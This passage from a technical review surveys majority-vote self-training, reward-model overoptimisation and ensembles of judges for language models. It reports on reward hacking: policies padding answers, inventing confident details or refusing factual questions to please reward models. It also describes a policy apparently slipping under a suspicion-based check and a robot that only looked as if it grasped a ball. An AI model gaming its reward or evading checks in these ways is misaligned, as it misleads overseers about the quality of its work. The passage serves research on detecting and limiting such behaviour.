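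In the main text, the second assumption is that every update increases the share. This isn't enough, because the share could keep rising without ever passing 0.5. The proof in the appendix uses a stricter version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. The probability left for other answers then shrinks geometrically. If every update reached the best policy, that probability would eventually fall by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ with each update.

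The researchers checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with between 7% and 15% of the vote, and after 50 steps all four had more than 98%.

### Early gains and a later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers, and tested it on problems from three competitions. At first, the model trained on majority votes did as well as the one trained on true answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising.

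Researchers tried five rewards based on votes or confidence and tuned four training settings for each. With nearly every combination, the model eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. In a deliberately extreme test, they collected one set of votes and made 1,024 updates without refreshing it. The model's reward reached its maximum, and its accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero.

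The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). At 90% per token, a ten-token response has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token response 0.003%, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others were higher when the model's average uncertainty per token was lower, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.

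He and colleagues tested whether training corrected a model's mistakes or only made the model more confident in them. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was not, much like the diagram solution in the example above.

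Small training sets were an exception. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, while with 512 or more it collapsed. Even training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong did no harm. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on two of the competitions had risen. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes a few answers and otherwise changes little, which fits its small KL divergence from the starting model. A simpler reason may also be that once all attempts at a problem agree, a reward that compares them with one another gives no attempt an advantage, so training on a small set may more or less stop.

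He and colleagues define the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the model's rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models it ranged from step 14 to step 195, and the models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. Measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth of the computation of a full training run. It requires the true answers, because the definition compares the model's rewards with the true ones, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing no true labels. The model's own reward can't be used to detect the collapse, since it rises both before and after.

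The researchers contrast these rewards with external ones, which come from a procedure such as running a program. Their experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking that (9 − 4) × 6 = 30 is much easier than working out how to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9. The model proposed solutions and was rewarded when it judged them correct. It did much better than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it found wrong answers that it would accept, but they recovered and its true score kept rising. The model was its own judge, which weakens this as evidence for external rewards. The result does suggest that a model's opinion is a safer reward when judging is much easier than solving. However, the base model succeeded with only one of the two judging instructions the researchers tried.

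### How wrong labels can cancel

The formula for a majority's share assumes the model learns each problem separately. In practice, training adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies them to one set of parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that this changes the result.

A problem's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and the true labels gave some signal. The majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of these problems, because the gradients from the rest of the batch pushed the parameters in the right direction.

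Whether wrong labels do damage therefore depends on error coherence, the degree to which mistakes across cases push the learner in the same direction instead of cancelling. A hundred pushes of equal strength in unrelated directions add up to about ten times one push, but a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of problems with a wrong label and $B$ the number of problems in a batch. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the errors on two problems and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between two true-label gradients. If a typical error is as large as a typical true-label gradient, the ratio $R$ of the misdirected part of the update to the true-label update satisfies

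$$R^2 = \varepsilon \times \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}$$

The table applies this to a case where 30% of the labels are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the measured value for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Problems in the batch | $R$ if errors are unrelated | $R$ if errors are as aligned as the true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

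A bigger batch removes unrelated errors but not shared ones. In the measurements, errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as errors from a completely random reward.

The researchers also compared the directions of the updates. They measured alignment by the cosine, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates with true labels don't align perfectly if they come from different problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.842. It was 0.831 between two majority-vote updates and 0.834 between one of each. Dividing out the noise gives

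$$\frac{0.834}{\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}} \approx 0.997$$

The estimates for all five models were within about 0.01 of 1, so at the start of training the votes pushed the models in the same average direction as the true answers would have.

Another experiment separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers randomly reversed 20% of the true labels for the 1.7B model's answers. The corrected alignment with the true update was 1.011, which is 1 within the margin of error. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, and the alignment fell to 0.287. At about 30%, the rule turned the update slightly away from the true direction, while random reversals still did no harm.

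Simple arithmetic explains the result for random errors. With 20% of labels reversed, a correct answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The expected advantage of a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.6, so training is slower and noisier but still favours correct answers. The rule, by contrast, reinforces the same false link between length and correctness on every problem.

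The comparison with resampling described at the start shows that training on labels can also correct answers to problems the labels don't cover. It used the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, and the majority answer to 66 of them was wrong before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct for 13 of these 66, while resampling alone corrected 4 of 55. Of the 68 majority answers that were correct before training, 3 became wrong, fewer than expected from resampling alone.

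True labels still did better. After 20 steps, training on true labels had raised the accuracy of single answers across MATH-500 by 26 percentage points, and training on votes had raised it by 24. But the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels and only to 77.2% with votes. Training on its own votes mostly made the model more likely to give, in one attempt, the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Sharpening predicts this, but it doesn't account for the 13 repaired majorities.

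### One problem or many, 26 steps or a thousand

The two papers disagree less than their titles and theories suggest. A model that trains on one problem alone has no other problems to correct it, so the vote entrenches itself. In a mixed batch, the other problems dominate. He and colleagues saw this too. They trained the model separately on six problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. (Those two were the ones that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so they were promising cases.)

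Much of the remaining difference comes from the length of training. The runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted 26 steps and used one model, from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs of He and colleagues also seemed to go well at first, and their worst results came hundreds of steps later.

It isn't clear what changes in between. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured errors over nine steps and found that they build up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but more slowly than the true signal. If that continued, the errors would matter less and less, and the model would not collapse. The paper suggests that votes may fail when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate. This fits poorly with the results of He and colleagues. Over 600 steps, their model stayed stable when it saw each of 32 problems 600 times, but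 collapsed when it saw each of 16,384 problems about once.

Votes that initially push a model in the right direction also don't guarantee that it will improve. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was one of the five models with such votes, but it got worse at mathematics in the majority-vote experiment described at the start.

Yu and colleagues made a third comparison, also with Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on six tests was 38.0 before training, 51.4 after training on 14,000 problems with true labels, and 42.2 after training on the same problems with majority votes as labels. Majority votes thus produced less than a third of the gain from true labels. The researchers' own method, RESTRAIN, relies less on the vote. It gives some credit to every answer according to how often it occurs, penalises all attempts when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to problems on which the starting model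 was inconsistent. RESTRAIN raised the average to 51.0, although part of that came from a science test on which it scored higher than training with true labels did. On the four mathematics tests, it produced about 80% of the gain from true labels.

### Two results that sharpening can't explain

Training that only concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already gives most often can't change a majority answer from wrong to right. It also can't systematically produce correct answers to problems where none of the model's earlier samples were correct. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use these two outcomes to test whether self-training has done more than concentrate probability in this way.

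Their method, CANON, makes more use of the agreeing answers than a reward does. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the program picks the most confident one that reaches the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this solution as input. The teacher then gives next-token probabilities at every token in all 32 attempts, and the model learns to match them without seeing the chosen solution. These probabilities also show where an attempt departs from the chosen solution, while a majority-vote reward indicates only whether the attempt matched the majority answer.

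The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the questions of each test, without the answers. This table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

| Test | Majority answer correct, before and after | At least one of 32 attempts correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (83 problems) | 69, 71 | 71, 75 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 17, 18 | 17, 20 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 13, 14 | 14, 19 |
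| GPQA-Diamond, science (198) | 123, 128 | 147, 146 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 477, 476 | 486, 484 |

On the three competition tests, the number of problems the model solved at least once rose by 12. The majority answer improved on all four of the harder tests, but by only nine problems out of 341, so the evidence for the first outcome is weak.

Luck also accounts for some of the newly solved problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row and a 28% chance of solving it at least once in the next 32 attempts. On AMC, the trained model solved 4 of the 12 problems the original had never solved, which luck alone could produce. The totals in the table are better evidence, because luck would also make the model fail some problems it had solved before. The trained model also stayed ahead of the original on AMC in a fresh set of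 64 attempts.

Single-attempt accuracy on AMC rose from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for majority-vote reinforcement learning and 76.9% for a teacher that read a verified correct solution. The model's own solutions were a poorer substitute for verified ones on GPQA, where they raised accuracy from 43.9% to 54.6%, compared with 62.5% for verified solutions.

The researchers varied the teacher's input to find the source of the gain. The AMC score was 66.6% with an empty placeholder, 69.5% with the majority answer but not its solution, and 69.9% with a solution to a different problem. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reasoning about the problem itself.

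Gkountouras and colleagues also show where the method does harm. They sorted 1,493 results by the state of the original majority.

| Original majority | Results | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, under half of the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct, at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, under half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

The method worked well overall on these tests because large wrong majorities were rare. A model can measure the size of a majority from its own votes, but it can't determine from them whether a large majority is right (second row) or wrong (last row). Large wrong majorities could be much more common on a subject with many popular misconceptions.

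The model also improved on problems outside the training set. After training on 339 unlabelled problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 32.5% to 41.7%, slightly above the 39.0% it reached through reinforcement learning with true labels. Its majority answers on AIME became slightly less accurate, but the test has only 30 problems, so neither comparison is precise.

The teacher had to stay frozen. When it changed along with the model, training collapsed within a few steps. Repeating the whole procedure with new solutions improved results by at most a point the second time and made them worse the third.

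### Repeated training on generated data

The phrase "model collapse" often refers to a different problem, the loss of variety when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. How much variety is lost depends on whether new data replace the old or add to them. Suppose a model only has to reproduce the share $p$ of "yes" answers in 100 real observations. It generates 100 answers, and the next model learns the share from those alone. On average the share doesn't change, but it drifts by chance, and if it reaches 0% or 100% it stays there. The remaining variety, measured by $p(1-p)$, falls by an average of 1% per generation, so 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. If each generation instead adds its 100 answers to everything collected so far, including the real observations, each new batch has less influence than the last. On average, more than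 99% of the variety then survives, however many generations follow. Accumulation keeps the model near its first estimate but doesn't correct it, so if the original 100 observations were unrepresentative, the generated answers will be too.

### Labels from somewhere else

Some methods avoid using a model's own answer to a question as the label for it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different companies answer each question in turn. Each model was given the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference for training. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. Models from different companies may share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model, but they aren't independent here because later models can copy an earlier mistake.

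In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) use BAGEL-7B, a model that can both interpret and generate images. Given a test question about an image, the model generates similar questions, sets their answers first, and then creates images to match. For example, it might set the tallest bar in a chart at 40 and then have the chart drawn that way. The model can therefore produce a correct label for a new question even if it can't answer the original one. For charts and diagrams, an ordinary drawing program works out the layout from the model's instructions, so a bar meant to reach 40 does reach 40. For photographs, the model itself checks whether the picture it made matches the label. Across 17 tests, the best version of the method improved scores by an average of 7.2% relative to the starting model, compared with 0.6% for majority-vote training.

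## Optimising a learned score until it stops tracking the goal

A majority vote comes from the model itself, so it could repeat the model's mistakes. Developers often train language models on a score derived from human judgements instead. A training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to grade, so a second model, the reward model, learns from a smaller set of human judgements to predict which answers people would like. The language model being trained, called the policy, then trains on those predictions. The reward model may be right about most answers and still mislead the policy, because training favours the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

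### From comparisons to a score

The human judgements are usually comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and training adjusts the scores to predict people's choices as well as possible. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

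Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question would leave all the predictions unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. The score can rank the answers to a question, but it has no fixed zero that would mark an answer as good.

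The simplest way to optimise such a score is best-of-$n$ selection. The policy writes $n$ answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays the same, but the answers that users see change, and their distribution has a KL divergence from the original of about

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled answers gives a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.19 nats for two answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. It usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, like the one in majority-vote training.

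### A model in place of the judges

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't specify how soon this happens or how much damage it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect systematically for reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

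The researchers needed to know the true quality of a great many answers, and human judgements would have cost too much. Instead they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on the optimisation, so the researchers could plot the true score and the proxy score side by side.

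The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the true score starts at zero, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because it makes the curve infinitely steep there.

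Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, so the true score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta) = 2.5$. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for every unit of $d$, although real proxy curves are less regular.

| Answers per question ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
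| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 lowers the true score by only 0.09, so the extra selection is mostly wasted effort. Generating 200 billion answers to one question is impractical, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Some runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) passed a KL divergence of 150, a $d$ of about 12. Distances under the two methods aren't directly comparable, though, because reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score instead of against distance.

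Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The larger policy began with a higher true score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

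### What the proxy curve leaves out

In practice, a learner has only the proxy column of that table, which doesn't show where the true score peaks. Best-of-$n$ keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, so drawing more answers can't lower the expected proxy score. That score goes up whether the true score is rising, level or falling, so its rise is almost no evidence that the answers are still getting better.

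The steepness of the proxy curve doesn't help either, because the same proxy scores could accompany a true score that kept rising to the last row if $\beta$ were 0.1 instead of 0.2. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy curves well.

Testing the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen is more informative, but those comparisons normally come from policies that nobody has yet optimised against it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, and those of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on such tests. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before giving a score do better than simpler ones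 on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them.

### Noise, unfamiliar answers and wrong features

Random noise in the reward model's scores is the mildest cause of the gap, since selecting for high scores picks out lucky answers as well as good ones. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the mean. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this noise can slow the rise in the true score but can't make it fall. It could explain why, in the table, the proxy score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance while the true score at first rises by only 1.

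Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose the compared answers were 50 to 300 words long and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, whatever their length. It would then give a rambling 2,000-word answer a very high score, and optimisation would push the policy towards such answers.

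A reward model can also rely on the wrong feature when it scores ordinary answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology.

These causes need different remedies. More comparisons of the same kind will average out noise. If the score is wrong on unfamiliar answers, people need to compare answers the policy now writes. If the score rewards the wrong feature, such as length, people need to compare answers in which that feature doesn't match quality, for example a short informative answer and a long empty one.

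In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies by reinforcement learning against two proxy reward models, one built on each family. Both reward models predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. They used the average of two larger reward models as the true score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the true score, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. In the run they describe in most detail, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. The true score levelled off but did not collapse.

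The researchers then asked the policies 300 factual questions, and 300 more about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
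| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so the policies trained against it learned to make them up. Those trained against the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. The policies therefore learned almost opposite habits from two equally accurate reward models. Even an average of true scores can hide a failure like this. The average true score on general requests hardly fell, although the Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model almost stopped answering factual questions.

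One fault, adopting a user's wrong suggestion, stayed about as common in the policies' answers. Both reward models gave similar scores to answers that adopted the suggestion and answers that didn't. A fault that has little effect on the score can persist without growing, whereas optimisation pushes the policy towards faults that raise the score.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the policy's own probabilities as the score:

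$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start, and $\lambda$ is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. There is no fixed reward model to exploit, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hump-shaped curve. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third similar method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their summaries improved and then got worse. Policies that were free to move a long way often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest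 model overoptimised soonest. IPO was less prone to the problem and showed little or none of it with the largest model.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a simple quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the score's accuracy on comparisons, both available during training, was clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

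An example adapted from Rafailov and colleagues shows one way this can happen. A question has three possible answers, equally likely at the start. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and the unjudged answer 98%. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training can shift a lot of probability to answers that no one has checked.

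### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

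In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, so even a perfect learner can't do better than pick the best of those. The best of $2M$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, and more optimisation can't find better answers beyond that point.

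The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the possible gain by about 41%. The formula levels off instead of turning down, so it gives the point where further distance stops being useful but doesn't predict how much harm the policy will do by going further.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-$n$ reached at each value. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. $\log M$ alone accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted very slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies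 with clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The evidence that the peak grows slowly with $M$ is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. The experiments selected and reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

Wang and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the proxy gain from selecting the best of 64 answers had no matching true gain. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

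### Limits on distance

A penalty on KL divergence can discourage a policy from moving so far that its true score falls. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given distance, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores widened. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation by itself also held back real improvement.

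A limit on distance also restricts good and bad changes alike. Correcting a factual error and adding a needless apology can move a policy by the same amount. Wang and colleagues trained their policies with a penalty throughout and credit it with preventing a collapse. Yet much of the gain in proxy score still didn't reflect real improvement, and the policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented more details than before. Finding the best limit requires some knowledge of the true score, and a limit that suits best-of-$n$ won't suit reinforcement learning.

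### Signs inside the training run

It would be more useful to be able to tell from the training run itself when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for stopping a run. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of those that were exploiting their reward model, but also 24.7% of the healthy ones. If half of all runs were exploiting their reward model, only about 61% of the runs stopped by this rule would be doing so. The loss levels off at similar points in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of the healthy runs.

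*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* examines the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In one comparison, eight overoptimised answers produced clearly different states from eight normal ones. This is promising because reading the states takes no human labels, although someone had already sorted those sixteen answers. The paper also found that the states for a single answer change a lot between training steps, so a change alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A detector would have to learn from examples which differences indicate overoptimisation, and a new kind of exploitation might not resemble those examples.

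### Asking several reward models

Reward models that make different mistakes should give different scores to an answer that exploits one model's mistake. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer using either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A larger reward model provided the true score, and in some experiments they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. With either rule, best-of-$n$ showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers per question. The plain average did not prevent overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a small KL penalty, one twentieth of the size that a single reward model required.

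Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They also combined five reward models, but they used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and read the resulting answers. Combining helped, and more so when the reward models came from different pretraining runs than when only the later training differed. But some faults survived in every combination because all five reward models had learned the same mistake and none penalised it. Summaries became too short when the reward models scored factual accuracy and too long when they scored overall quality, and assistants overused stock formats.

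The two experiments test different things. Coste and colleagues measured success with the same model that had labelled the data, so if that model overrated long answers, a reward model that favoured them would be counted as correct. Their method removed mistakes that the reward models had made in learning the labels, but it couldn't reveal mistakes in the labels themselves.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that analysing the scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose that every judge gives an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge overrates it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is any statistic calculated from them.

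Low disagreement can even be a bad sign, as it was with the three judges who always erred together. Let each of $J$ judges make errors with a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the error in their average score, and their expected disagreement, are

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}(1 - \rho)$$

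Four judges with unrelated errors have an error variance of 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.75. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.075 while the error variance rises to 0.925. The second panel looks far more reliable because its judges agree more, but its error variance is nearly four times as high. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8.

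Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average score given by four models from different families. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the scores from their Qwen and Llama reward models. Its answers became much longer, and independent judges preferred them to the starting policy's answers 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when the policy was trained on only one reward model.

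*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising an average of reward models works well if that average is close to the true reward. An error shared by the models keeps the average from being close, so the result is consistent with both the successes and the failures.

### Going back to people

Fresh human labels can correct errors that the reward models share, provided that people don't share them too. They help most with unfamiliar answers. After some training, people compare the answers that the policy now writes, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and training continues. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

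$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 10$, a single stage gives a true score of about 5.4 and four stages give about 8.2. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so new labels don't recover what the policy loses to noise. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi in which repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

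Checking a small random sample of answers may be enough to help. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of the checked answers with the true score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by a lot. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected penalty the same, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Independent judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66.6% of the time after training without checks, 67.2% with 2% of answers checked, and 71.4% with 20% checked. Rare checks did little, partly because a few heavily penalised answers dominated each update.

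They also tried checking only answers that looked suspicious because the policy's reward model scored them much higher than a reward model from the other family did. Per check, this worked about as well as random checking, but the policy could avoid checks by keeping the gap between the two scores below a threshold. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, though the difference from random checking was small enough to be chance.

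The checks in these experiments came from larger reward models, which were at least consistent. People agree with one another on only about 60% to 75% of such comparisons, according to Coste and colleagues, so human checks would be noisier and would need more labels. People can also share a mistake. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the same judges would have rewarded the same trick. An experiment with a gold model can't detect this kind of failure, because the gold model's scores are used as the truth.

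## New ability, or old ability used more often

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judges with a verifiable reward, which comes from comparing an answer with a reference answer, running a program's tests or using a proof checker. These rewards are rarely wrong, but even a model trained on correct rewards may only learn to repeat its existing successes more reliably. It learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from.

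GRPO, the most common training method, has the model write a group of $G$ attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The method then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. (A small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.) The same happens if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

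$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

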